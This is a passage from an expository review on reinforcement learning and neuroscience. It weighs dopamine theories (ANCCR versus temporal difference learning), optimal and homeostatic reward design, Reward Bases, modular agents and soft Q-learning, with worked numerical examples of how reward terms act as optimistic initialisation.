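Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). They argue that animals learn by looking back from a meaningful event to find its cause. For example, a child who gets an ice cream can remember the bell that came before it, which is easier than predicting what will follow every sound. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth learning.

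The model first estimates how often the cue came before the reward, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how often the reward follows the cue:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward)/p(cue)

If a mouse smells fruit before 90% of the berries it finds, and smells fruit three times as often as it finds a berry, the chance that a smell leads to a berry is 0.9/3 = 0.3.

*Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* describes rats that learned two cues, each for a different food, and also received one of the foods without a cue. In this test, a causal model explained their dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement learning model did.

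In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They taught mice that odour A led to water 75% of the time. One group then received extra water without warning, and another received the same extra water after odour C. Licking and the dopamine response to odour A both fell in the first group. In the second, licking didn't fall and the dopamine response fell less. Odour A preceded half of all rewards in both groups, so simply looking back from each reward can't explain the difference.

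Temporal difference learning can explain this if the wait between trials has its own value. Ignoring discounting, odour A is worth 0.75. If unannounced water raises the value of the wait from 0 to 0.3, the prediction error when odour A arrives falls from 0.75 to 0.45. If odour C announces the extra water, the mouse can credit odour C instead, and the value of the wait stays low.

This explanation depends on how the mouse represents the time between trials. A version of the model that did not represent this time predicted no change in either group, while a version with perfect timing predicted a fall in both. Qian and colleagues could therefore have chosen a representation to fit the data. However, neural networks that they trained with temporal difference learning developed representations similar to their best handmade one, which weakens this objection. A commentary in the same journal issue,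 *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concluded that the results reaffirmed the prediction-error theory.

A 2026 reply from supporters of ANCCR, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, suggests that mice may treat different odours before the same reward as partly equivalent. If every reward follows an odour of some kind, a general link between odours and water survives and protects the response to odour A. This might save the looking-back theory, but it adds an assumption about how mice represent the task.

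Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for ANCCR in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They taught mice that a tone led to sugar water and varied the time between trials. The last column of the table shows the number of trials multiplied by the interval.

| Interval between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
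|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

Increasing the interval between trials tenfold, up to ten minutes, made each trial about ten times as effective. The dopamine response to the tone changed in the same way, appearing after 36 trials at one-minute intervals and 3.6 trials at ten-minute intervals. Burke and colleagues also tested other explanations. Giving mice only six trials a day at one-minute intervals didn't speed up learning, and neither did leaving them in the apparatus afterwards.

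ANCCR predicts this rule because it updates the link between cue and reward only when a reward arrives. To cover the same stretch of past time, each update must be larger when rewards are rarer. The best temporal difference model that Burke and colleagues tested did not reproduce the rule. It came much closer when they scaled its learning rate by the interval, but the standard theory doesn't predict that scaling. Even the scaled version learned too slowly at long intervals and didn't match the final dopamine responses.

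Making the step size proportional to the time between rewards could help a continual learner, whatever dopamine turns out to signal. With a constant step size, an agent's memory covers a fixed number of visits. With a proportional one, it covers a fixed amount of time. That suits a world that changes with the seasons, where a mouse that visits a hedge a tenth as often should give each visit more weight.

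The dispute was still open in 2026. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either improve the temporal difference account significantly or abandon it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, published in October, still lists ANCCR among the alternatives. But both theories need some events to matter to the animal before it learns anything, so neither explains where primary rewards come from.

### What neuroscience might teach about reward

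Khetarpal and colleagues hoped that neuroscience would help explain the origins of reward. They considered it unclear what people maximise, and largely a mystery how people make long-term decisions when rewards are rare or delayed. Besides the suggestion about average reward, they listed these leads:

- People prefer to gain knowledge even when it doesn't help them predict anything.
- Stress can selectively change the brain's reward signal.
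- Researchers have studied dopamine extensively as a possible reward signal.
- Dopamine may train the prefrontal cortex to become a learning system in its own right.
- Reinforcement learning may not explain some sophisticated human learning, which may depend on the brain's executive functions.

Only the first two contain much about what the brain rewards, while the others are mainly about how it learns. Even with a complete list of human rewards, a designer would need a way to judge whether a reward is good before choosing which ones to copy.

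### The optimal reward framework

Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed such a test in 2009. Their optimal reward framework separates the objective reward, which states what the designer wants, from the subjective reward, which the agent learns from. As Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, describe it, the designer can't change the task but can choose the subjective reward. The designer lets agents learn from different candidates, measures how much objective reward each agent collects over its life, and keeps the best candidate:

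best subjective reward = the f that maximises E[total objective reward | the agent learns from f]

The expectation E is over the environments the agent might face. Evolution can act as the designer, with reproductive success as the objective. A mouse has offspring too rarely, and too long after the actions that made them possible, to learn much from that reward alone. Hunger and thirst give it more frequent feedback.

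A limited agent can do better on the designer's goal by learning from a different reward, although an unlimited agent that already knew how to maximise the objective would gain nothing from this. In the earlier example, a mouse with a discount factor of 0.8 preferred the hedge, with a discounted return of 2.22, even though the oak had the higher average reward. The designer can correct for the mouse's short-sightedness by raising the subjective reward at the oak from 3 to 4. This raises the oak's discounted return from 1.83 to 2.44, so the mouse chooses the oak and its average objective reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 per step.

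Dubey and colleagues point to other limits, including that the agent usually doesn't know how long it will live. Objective reward is counted from the agent's first action, while ordinary learning rules aim at good choices later. Simple learners also explore badly when rewards are rare, and a different reward can lead them to try more actions.

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the idea in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The objective was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. An agent was hungry unless it had just eaten, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. The best subjective reward they found was:

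| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore got slightly more reward when it wasn't thirsty, although drinking earned no objective reward. A fed agent got twice as much reward when thirsty as when not, which few designers would have chosen by hand.

### Rewards that fit only one learner

Designers rarely search so systematically. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward function's results depend on the learner, using a version of the hunger and thirst task with 5,196 reward functions.

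They ranked the reward functions by how well Q-learning agents did on the objective, then changed the discount factor and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was only 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. Each ranking averaged only ten runs per reward function, so chance may have lowered the correlations. But when they repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times, the differences remained. With one reward function, agents spent roughly 5,000 to 20,000 training steps fed at a discount factor of 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8.

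The best reward function also depended on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by people. In five of the six pairs of algorithms, the two did best with different reward functions. The exception was PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, which both did best with the plain objective reward.

They also asked 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the task. Twenty-two of them tried more than one reward and settled on one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had rejected an alternative that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. More seriously, 53% of all participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. Most had rated how good each condition was without working out how the rewards would add up. One gave 1 for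 being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative rewards for being thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink forever.

All of this evidence comes from one small grid world, so the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain. But the optimal reward framework implies that the best reward depends to some extent on the learner. If a subjective reward helps by correcting a learner's weaknesses, a learner with different weaknesses may need a different reward. In the hedge and oak example, a mouse with a discount factor of 0.9 already prefers the oak and doesn't need the extra reward. Evolution shaped primary rewards for particular brains and bodies, so a reward that works well for a mouse may not help an artificial agent that explores, remembers and discounts differently.

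## Rewards that depend on bodily needs

A berry is worth more to a hungry mouse than to a full one. Psychologists long ago proposed that food and water are rewarding because they reduce a need, which they called drive reduction. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a formula for primary reward that a learning algorithm can use. Homeostasis is the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits.

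### Reward as a fall in drive

The theory describes the body by a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, one for each regulated quantity. Each level has a set point h*, which is its ideal value. Drive is the distance between the levels and their set points:

D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m set the shape of this distance, and n = m = 2 gives the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

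Suppose a mouse has set points of 100 for energy and 100 for water, and its drive is the straight-line distance from them. At energy 60 and water 90, its drive is √(40² + 10²) = 41.2. Food that provides 30 units of energy lowers the drive to √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so the reward is the drop in drive, 27.1.

| Energy and water before | Outcome | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
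| 60 and 90 | Food worth 30 | 41.2 | 14.1 | 27.1 |
| 60 and 90 | Water worth 10 | 41.2 | 40.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 and 90 | Food worth 30 | 10.0 | 31.6 | −21.6 |
| 100 and 90 | Water worth 10 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The food becomes a punishment when the mouse has enough energy, because eating it pushes the mouse's energy level past the set point. The water is worth much less when the mouse is also hungry. Keramati and Gutkin cite many experiments in which one need suppresses another in this way. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

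If drive is measured as straight-line distance and food is the mouse's only need, 30 units of food give a reward of 30 whether the mouse is short by 40 or by 60. But hungrier rats work harder for food, so Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortage, and the same food gives a reward of 1,500 at a shortage of 40 and 2,700 at a shortage of 60. This shape also makes the agent avoid risk. At a shortage of 40, a guaranteed 20 units give a reward of 1,200, while an even chance of 40 units or nothing gives 800 on average.

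Digestion takes time, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much an outcome will reduce drive. They support this with an experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water. The animals learned to peck a new key when it delivered water to the mouth, but not when it delivered the same water straight to the stomach. Yet the total amount of water determined when they had had enough, whichever route it took. The reward therefore depends on an estimate that can be wrong, which may be why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

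### Discounting and preparing for future needs

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided it discounts the future. In discrete time steps, with Dₜ as the drive at step t, the discounted return from the start is

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can raise the return only by lowering its future drive. Without discounting, 1 − γ is zero and this argument fails, because the rewards over any finite period add up to the first drive minus the last, whatever happens in between. Suppose one mouse's drive falls from 40 to 0 and stays there, while another's rises from 40 to 80, stays at 80 for a step and then falls to 0. Both mice collect a total reward of 40. At γ = 0.9, their returns are 40 and 24.8, so the first mouse does better.

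Keramati and Gutkin take this to explain why animals discount, but the explanation depends on rewarding *changes* in drive. Rewarding changes also creates a problem for average reward, which Sutton and Barto recommend for endless tasks. Every policy that keeps drive within bounds has a long-run average homeostatic reward of zero, so a comfortable mouse and a permanently half-starved one score the same. A designer who wants to use average reward could make the reward −D at each step instead.

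The theory also explains how animals can act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature, but this drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with a homeostatic reward learned the same response, because warming up after the cue kept its temperature closer to the set point over the following day.

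Keramati and Gutkin also argue that such an agent learns to avoid dangerous bodily states without ever entering them. A simulated agent that started 30 units from its set point never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million steps. But each action moved its level by only one unit, so the agent always had time to learn from small punishments. A mouse may not have time to learn if a single poisonous berry can kill it.

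### The same act with a different reward

Homeostatic rewards can make a world non-stationary for the agent even when nothing outside its body changes. Suppose a mouse keeps a single value for eating at the hedge, and that value has settled at 27.1. For a while, the mouse then starts each trip at energy 100 and water 90, so each meal earns −21.6. With a step size of 0.1, the value stays positive for seven meals and turns negative after the eighth. When hunger returns, the mouse has to learn to value eating there again, but it may not try the hedge because the value is now negative.

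One solution is to include the body's levels in the situation, as Keramati and Gutkin do. The rule for rewards is then fixed, but the agent has more to learn. With 100 possible levels each for energy and water, a table needs 10,000 entries for every combination of place and action. A neural network can generalise between levels, but it may guess badly about a need the agent has never had.

Rats can act on a bodily need they have never had before. In one experiment, they learned that one lever came with sweet liquid and another with extremely salty water, which they disliked. The experimenters then gave them drugs that imitate severe salt deprivation, a state they had never been in. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before they had tasted the salt in this new state. Ordinary temporal difference learning can't explain this, because the lever's value should stay negative until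 the rat tastes the salt again.

### One value for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simple way to get this flexibility. The agent learns a separate value Vᵢ for each kind of reward rᵢ, such as food or water, and each value has its own prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

To choose what to do, the agent adds up the values, weighting each by its present need mᵢ:

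V = Σ mᵢVᵢ

If the weights stay constant, this gives the same total as ordinary temporal difference learning, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. If they change, the total changes at once. Suppose a mouse has learned these values:

| | Food value | Water value | Total when hungry (weights 1 and 0.2) | Total when thirsty (weights 0.2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
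| Hedge | 5 | 1 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Stream | 0.5 | 4 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

When the mouse becomes thirsty, it switches from the hedge to the stream without relearning anything, and it keeps what it knows about food for when it gets hungry again. The successor features described earlier offer similar flexibility. Millidge and colleagues compared their Reward Bases method with a related one, the successor representation, which stores how often each place will follow every other place. In a room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, the two did about equally well when the valuable object changed, but Reward Bases stored 36 × 3 = 108 numbers and the successor representation stored 36 × 36 = 1,296.

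However, Reward Bases can only approximate the homeostatic reward. It gives every unit of food the same weight, but the fall in drive from each unit depends on how much the mouse has already eaten. At energy 100 and water 90, the slope of the drive gives weights of 0 for food and 1 for water. The method therefore gives food worth 30 a reward of 0, but the true reward is −21.6 because eating it would push energy past its target. The total is also calculated as if present needs were permanent. A hungry mouse values all the berries it might find later as if it would stay just as hungry, although it will be less hungry after eating the first few.

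### Evidence from neurons and behaviour

If the brain learns separate values, different dopamine neurons should respond to different kinds of reward. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published study that had recorded individual dopamine neurons while presenting cues for different kinds of reward. It recorded 19 neurons from one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana.

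They reanalysed these recordings and found that the responses of 7 of the 19 neurons depended on the kind of reward as well as on how much the monkey liked it. When they shuffled the labels "juice" and "banana" 1,000 times, they never found as many. One neuron fired less than usual after the cue for the larger piece of banana, although this was the monkey's second-favourite reward. That makes sense if the neuron signals errors about liquid, since banana gives less liquid than the average reward in the experiment. But most neurons seemed to mix errors about both kinds of reward, so the data don't support the simplest version of the model, in which each kind has its own group of neurons. Millidge and colleagues showed in simulation that a network can learn the right values from such mixed signals. The result is suggestive but needs repeating in more than one animal.

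As described earlier, dopamine responses fall as soon as a food becomes less desirable. Reward Bases reproduces this effect in rats that had just eaten their fill of either food or sugar, as well as the behaviour of the salt-deprived rats. Both results depend partly on how Millidge and colleagues set up the model. They fitted the need weights to the dopamine data and assumed that rats already keep a separate value for salt. Research on salt also supports *homeostatic reinforcement learning*. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to dopamine responses that depend on both the need for salt and its taste.

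Unlike the basic version of Reward Bases, animals don't seem to learn equally about all rewards at all times. When researchers trained animals that were full to expect food after a cue, the animals' dopamine neurons later responded as if the animals had never learned about the cue. Millidge and colleagues therefore multiply each prediction error by the current need, so that learning about food slows down when the animal is full. This fits the data better, but it also means that a continual learner learns little about rewards it doesn't currently need. For example, a mouse that passes a new stream when it isn't thirsty learns little that would help it find water later.

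### One learner for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether separate learners help an artificial agent. Their modules divide knowledge by need, whereas the modular networks that reduce forgetting divide it by task. The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different area. Its four internal levels started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step, and each had a set point of 5. The agent ran for 30,000 steps without restarts.

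One version of the agent was a single deep Q-network that learned from the fall in total drive. The other version had four smaller Q-networks, each learning from the fall in one need's drive. It added up the four networks' values for each action and chose the action with the highest sum. Both versions had about 1.09 million weights and received the same inputs.

The modular agent needed far less random exploration. Both agents began by acting at random and gradually reduced the share of random actions to 1%. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better with longer phases, but the modular agent with a one-step phase matched or outperformed the best single networks. They attribute this to each module learning from actions that the other modules drive. When the thirst module leads the mouse to the stream, for example, the hunger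 module learns what food is there. The modular agent also reached steady levels sooner, while the single network first overshot its set points.

To test robustness, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through each agent's life, a value the agent had never experienced. Across 50 runs, the modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single-network agent's other levels were disrupted and didn't clearly recover.

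The reward formula may explain much of this difference. Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2, so a level stuck 15 units from its set point contributes 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum inside the square root. Suppose each of the other three levels is off by 1. If the fourth level is at its set point, correcting one of the three reduces total drive by √3 − √2, or about 0.32. If the fourth is stuck 15 units away, the same correction reduces total drive by only about 0.002, so the single network gets almost no reward for meeting its other needs. The modular agent's rewards for those needs don't change. A fairer test of the architecture would give a single network the sum of the four separate rewards.

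In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and colleagues extended the work to a wider range of simulated worlds, including ones that changed over time. Modular agents again explored without outside encouragement and coped better with change. They also kept their levels under control better than single networks as the number of needs grew. The researchers attributed the last two advantages to this built-in exploration and more efficient representations.

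### Balancing nutrients over the long term

These grid worlds test whether agents can keep their levels steady, but real animals often can't meet all their needs at once. If the only available food has too much of one nutrient and too little of another, an animal has to eat too much of the first, too little of the second, or both. Biologists have found several ways in which animals compromise. Suppose an animal would ideally eat 10 units each of a red and a blue nutrient, but its only food has three units of red for every unit of blue:

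| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance: get as near as possible to the ideal | 12 | 4 |
| Equal distance: make the excess equal the shortage | 15 | 5 |
| No interaction: ignore red and eat enough blue | 30 | 10 |

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) reproduced all three patterns with a simulated four-legged animal. It had eight joints and learned with PPO to walk to red and blue food. Its main reward was the fall in squared distance from its set points, with small penalties for effort and bad posture. This reward was the same in all the main comparisons, and only the animal's metabolism differed. The closest-distance pattern appeared when each nutrient simply ran down over time. The equal-distance pattern appeared when the body could convert an excess of one nutrient into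 the other. The no-interaction pattern appeared when the body discarded extra red at once, so red never affected the reward. Changing the reward's weight on each nutrient also changed the long-term pattern.

The same reward formula can therefore produce different eating habits in different bodies, and a designer who copies the reward without the body may get unexpected behaviour. Much of each eating pattern was built into the metabolism, which makes the match with real animals less surprising. The nutrients and set points were hypothetical. Yoshida and colleagues froze the policy before testing it, so the study shows that a homeostatic reward can produce lasting habits, but not that the animal could keep learning if its metabolism changed.

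### When separate values don't add up

Separate values are useful only if the agent can combine them into good decisions. *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) identifies two ways this can fail.

The first affects agents that use a separate Q-learner for each need, like the one Dulberg and colleagues built. Each Q-learner calculates values as if it will control all later choices, but the learners share one body. Say a mouse needs food and water equally, so each has a weight of one half. The path to the left leads to a fork, where the mouse can have either 6 units of food or 6 units of water. The path to the right leads to a juicy fruit with 4 units of each. Going left is worth ½ × 6 = 3, because the mouse can take only one of the two, and going right is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4. But the food learner's value for the left path is 6, based on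 taking the food at the fork, and the water learner's value is also 6, based on taking the water. The weighted sum for the left path is ½ × 6 + ½ × 6 = 6, so the mouse goes left.

In Mahajan and Seymour's example, the true values of two paths were 3.5 and 4.5, but the combined values were both 5, so the agent chose between the paths at random. Such errors probably mattered less in Dulberg and colleagues' experiments, because their discount factor was only 0.5, so later choices counted for little.

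The second problem affects agents that learn the value of what they currently do, as in Reward Bases. Suppose a mouse's path leads to a fork with berries on one side and a stream on the other. During a dry month, the mouse always turns towards the stream. Its food value for the path falls towards zero, since the path no longer leads it to food. When the mouse gets hungry again, it undervalues the path, although the berries are still there. Changing the weights doesn't itself erase the food value, but the learning that follows can erase it. Scaling each prediction error by the current need should slow this down, because a mouse that isn't hungry would barely update its food values. In Mahajan and Seymour's simulations, such scaling helped slightly at best.

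Most existing experiments can't show whether brains have either problem, because they use tasks with only one step, where all these learning rules make the same predictions.

### A remedy with a default policy

Mahajan and Seymour propose soft Q-learning, in which the agent pays a cost for departing from a default policy π_d. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and the default, multiplied by a number τ (tau). Instead of the highest action value in a situation, the learning rule then uses a softer maximum:

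V(s) = τ log Σ π_d(a) exp[Q(s,a)/τ]

If the default chooses equally between two actions worth 6 and 0, this is 5.3 at τ = 1 and 3.9 at τ = 5. A small τ brings it close to the maximum, and a large one brings it close to the default policy's average. The agent combines its values for different needs in the same way, with weights wᵢ:

Q(s,a) = τ log Σ wᵢ exp[Qᵢ(s,a)/τ]

The result is exactly right for an agent whose reward also combines food and water by this formula, but that agent has a different goal from one that wants the largest weighted sum. In the fruit example, at τ = 1, the soft method values the left path at 5.3 and the right path at 4, so the mouse still goes left. This choice is now correct because the new reward favours a lot of one thing over a moderate amount of both. Whether the new reward is an improvement depends on what the mouse's body needs. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge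 that combining values this way can fit human behaviour poorly when people are explicitly trying to maximise a weighted sum. They also tested adding the soft values, which is close to optimal for an ordinary sum.

The remedy does better on the second problem, because each soft Q-learner estimates what the agent *could* get, even while the agent pursues something else. Mahajan and Seymour tested this in a grid with four rooms and three goals, where the goal that mattered changed every 1,000 episodes. Soft Q-learning earned the most reward. The successor representation had kept up with Reward Bases in Millidge and colleagues' open room, but here it took orders of magnitude more steps than soft Q-learning to reach an old goal that had become important again. The test shows that soft Q-learning protects separate values, but it gives little evidence of how well soft Q-learning balances several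 needs at once, because the agent pursued one goal at a time.

The default policy can also slowly follow the agent's own behaviour, which gives the agent something like habits. In another simulation, the agent's choices sometimes temporarily stopped affecting its rewards. Agents with such habits mostly stuck to their earlier choices during these periods and earned more overall than ordinary Q-learners. The habits add some stability without freezing the values, though they would presumably slow the agent's adaptation to a permanent change.

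### Conflicts between needs and the origin of set points

Even if every learner's values are accurate, a learner whose rewards happen to be larger will dominate a simple sum, so the designer has to decide how much each need should count, such as how much food a given amount of water is worth. Dulberg and colleagues leave this coordination problem open and suggest that another reinforcement learning agent could adjust the weights, though that agent would need its own reward.

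A designer also has to choose the set points. Keramati and Gutkin treat them, along with n and m, as quantities that evolution adjusts. Dulberg and colleagues simply use set points of 5. For some of a robot's needs, such as battery charge and temperature, engineers can find sensible set points from the hardware. Yoshida and colleagues also list housework among the demands on a household robot, but housework has no obvious ideal level for the robot's body to regulate.

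In the optimal reward framework, a homeostatic reward is a subjective reward, so it still needs testing against an objective. Dulberg and colleagues judged their agents by how close they stayed to the set points, which is nearly the same as the reward. This measure shows which agents regulate themselves well, but not whether the set points were well chosen.

The agent must also know the state of its body. Hunger and thirst are fairly easy to sense, but an injury may not be. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) treats injury as a hidden state that an animal has to infer. This can explain why an animal would probe a sore leg even though it hurts, since the pain helps it infer whether the leg has healed. Under a purely homeostatic reward, the pain is a loss, and the information has value only if it helps the animal meet its needs later.

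## Rewards that depend on expectation, comparison and novelty

A mouse's reward can also depend on what it has come to expect, what it aspires to and where it has already been. People quickly get used to a better standard of living, and they compare what they have with what they want. Both habits make people less happy, so it's puzzling that evolution kept them. Dubey and colleagues suggest that these habits help a learner find more reward. They tested this by applying the optimal reward framework to simulated agents.

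### A reward with three parts

The subjective reward in these simulations is

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

In this formula, r is the objective reward, Q is the agent's current value for the action it has just taken, and ρ (rho) is an aspiration level that the designer chooses. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1. The expectation term, r − Q, resembles the reward prediction error but leaves out the value of the next situation. Suppose all three weights are 1 and ρ is 0.9. If the mouse's Q for searching the hedge is 0.6, a berry worth 1 gives 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5. Once Q has risen to 1, the same berry gives 1.1, and an empty trip gives 0 − 1 − 0.9 = −1.9.

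Dubey and colleagues illustrate the effect with four places in a row. The agent starts at the first place, the food is at the fourth, and all values start at zero. An agent that learns from the objective reward alone gets 0 until it reaches the food, so it values every action equally and wanders. An agent with only the comparison term and an aspiration of 0.95 gets −0.95 at the first place. Its value for that place soon falls below its value for the second, which is still 0, so the agent moves on. The same happens at the second and third places. At the food it gets 0.05 per step, and it stays.

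After 50 steps the food moves to the first place. The ordinary agent values the fourth place so highly by then that it fails to find the food in the remaining 50 steps. The comparison agent gets a reward of −0.95 for each step at the empty place and soon leaves. An agent with both the expectation and comparison terms gets about −2 on its first step without food and leaves soonest.

The main test of a changing world used a 7 × 7 grid with walls, poison and places that were hard to leave. The agent lived for 5,000 steps and earned a reward of 1 for each step at the food, which moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. The table shows results for the best agent of each kind over 100 versions of the grid.

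| Parts of the reward | Mean objective reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 840 | 578 |
| Expectation only | 1,483 | 767 |
| Comparison only | 2,669 | 540 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,846 | 588 |

Comparison accounts for most of the improvement. Adding expectation gained another 177, which is small compared with the variation between grids. The search for the best weights and the final evaluation also seem to have used the same 100 grids, which favours rewards with more weights to tune.

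### Aspiration as a starting value

An ordinary Q-learner can reproduce the effect of the comparison term exactly if its values start high enough. Suppose an agent subtracts ρ from every reward and starts with values of zero. Now add the constant ρ/(1 − γ) to all its values and call the results Q⁺. Its prediction error is then

r − ρ + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q⁺(s',a') − Q⁺(s,a)

The right-hand side is the error of an ordinary agent that learns from r alone. The two agents therefore make the same updates, and the only effect of ρ is that the ordinary agent's values start at ρ/(1 − γ) instead of zero. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change which action has the highest value, so the two agents also choose the same actions. The weight w₃ multiplies every value by the same number, which doesn't change the choice either.

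*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proved this result for a wider class of added rewards. The proof covers agents that, like these, usually take the action they estimate to be best and sometimes take a random one. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, but the changing grid meets them because the agents learned with a table and lived a single life without restarts.

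In the changing grid, the best comparison agent had ρ = 0.9, and γ was 0.99. It was therefore an ordinary Q-learner with starting values of 90, in a world where staying at the food forever is worth 100. Such an agent values untried actions almost as highly as the best possible one, so it tries them.

The same optimism explains why the mouse leaves a food place once it is empty. Suppose the mouse has stayed at the food until the value of staying settled at 100, and has never tried one of the other directions. With a step size of 0.1, the value of staying falls by 0.1% per step after the food disappears. If the untried direction has a value of 0, the mouse never leaves by choice. If values started at 95, the untried direction still has that value, and the mouse leaves after 52 steps. A comparison mouse with ρ = 0.95 also leaves after 52 steps, because its values are 5 and 0 instead of 100 and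 95.

When the aspiration is constant, the comparison term is algebraically equivalent to optimistic starting values of ρ/(1 − γ). Dubey and colleagues also tested the two against each other and concluded that the comparison term can't be reduced to optimistic starting values. A simulation could find a difference if it used other starting values or if the aspiration changed.

Subtracting a constant can still be useful with neural networks, because making a network output 90 for every possible input is harder than filling a table with 90s. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) therefore divides rewards in Atari games by the size of the first nonzero reward and subtracts 1 − γ at every step. By the formula above, this is the same as starting all values at 1, the scaled size of that first reward. According to the paper, in tasks that end, the subtraction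 encourages agents to finish as soon as possible to avoid further losses.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), extended the idea to deep reinforcement learning. In a maze with a single reward at the far corner, ordinary Q-learning with rewards shifted downward found the goal faster than an agent that earned a bonus for rarely tried actions. They point out that an agent must try an action before it can receive the bonus, while optimistic values make the action attractive beforehand. However, a network's weights are shared, so a worse-than-expected outcome in one place can also lower the values of similar places that the agent hasn't visited.

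### Expectation as impatience

The expectation term also amounts to a change in ordinary settings. If w₁ is 1 and w₃ is 0, the update becomes

Q ← Q + α(1 + w₂)[r + (γ/(1 + w₂)) max Q(s',a') − Q]

This is Q-learning with the step size multiplied by 1 + w₂ and the discount factor divided by 1 + w₂. Also setting w₁ to zero only rescales the rewards.

The best expectation-only agent in the changing grid had w₂ = 0.9 and α = 0.9, which gave it an effective discount factor of 0.99/1.9, or 0.52. When the food disappeared, the value of staying fell by 82% on the first empty step. An agent with the same α that learned from the objective reward alone would lose 0.9%. Most of the difference comes from the discount factor. Lowering it to 0.52 without changing the step size would produce a 43% drop, while increasing the effective step size alone would produce a 1.7% drop.

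An agent that adjusts faster also gives less weight to distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.52, food 12 steps away is worth about 0.0004 times as much as food at hand. A table can preserve such small differences, but a neural network with noisy estimates might lose them. The expectation term can also change which policy the agent prefers, while a constant aspiration can't change which policy is best. The mouse from the first section, with a discount factor of 0.9, prefers the oak to the hedge. If w₂ is just 0.1, its discount factor drops to 0.82 and the hedge has the higher return from the nest (2.48 compared with 2.12), even though the oak gives more food per step.

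With both terms, the best agent in the changing grid had w₂ = 0.1, w₃ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.9. The same algebra turns it into an ordinary Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.9 and starting values of 7.7, where staying at the food forever is worth 10. In principle, then, an ordinary Q-learner could achieve the same gain without the brain-like reward. Dubey and colleagues tuned the step size and the share of random actions for every agent, but they fixed the discount factor at 0.99 and the starting values at zero. The ordinary agent therefore scored 840 without any tuning of the two settings that the new terms adjust. The results are still evidence that expectation and comparison can help a learner, but not that a designer needs such a reward, though changing a reward may have been easier for evolution than raising every starting value.

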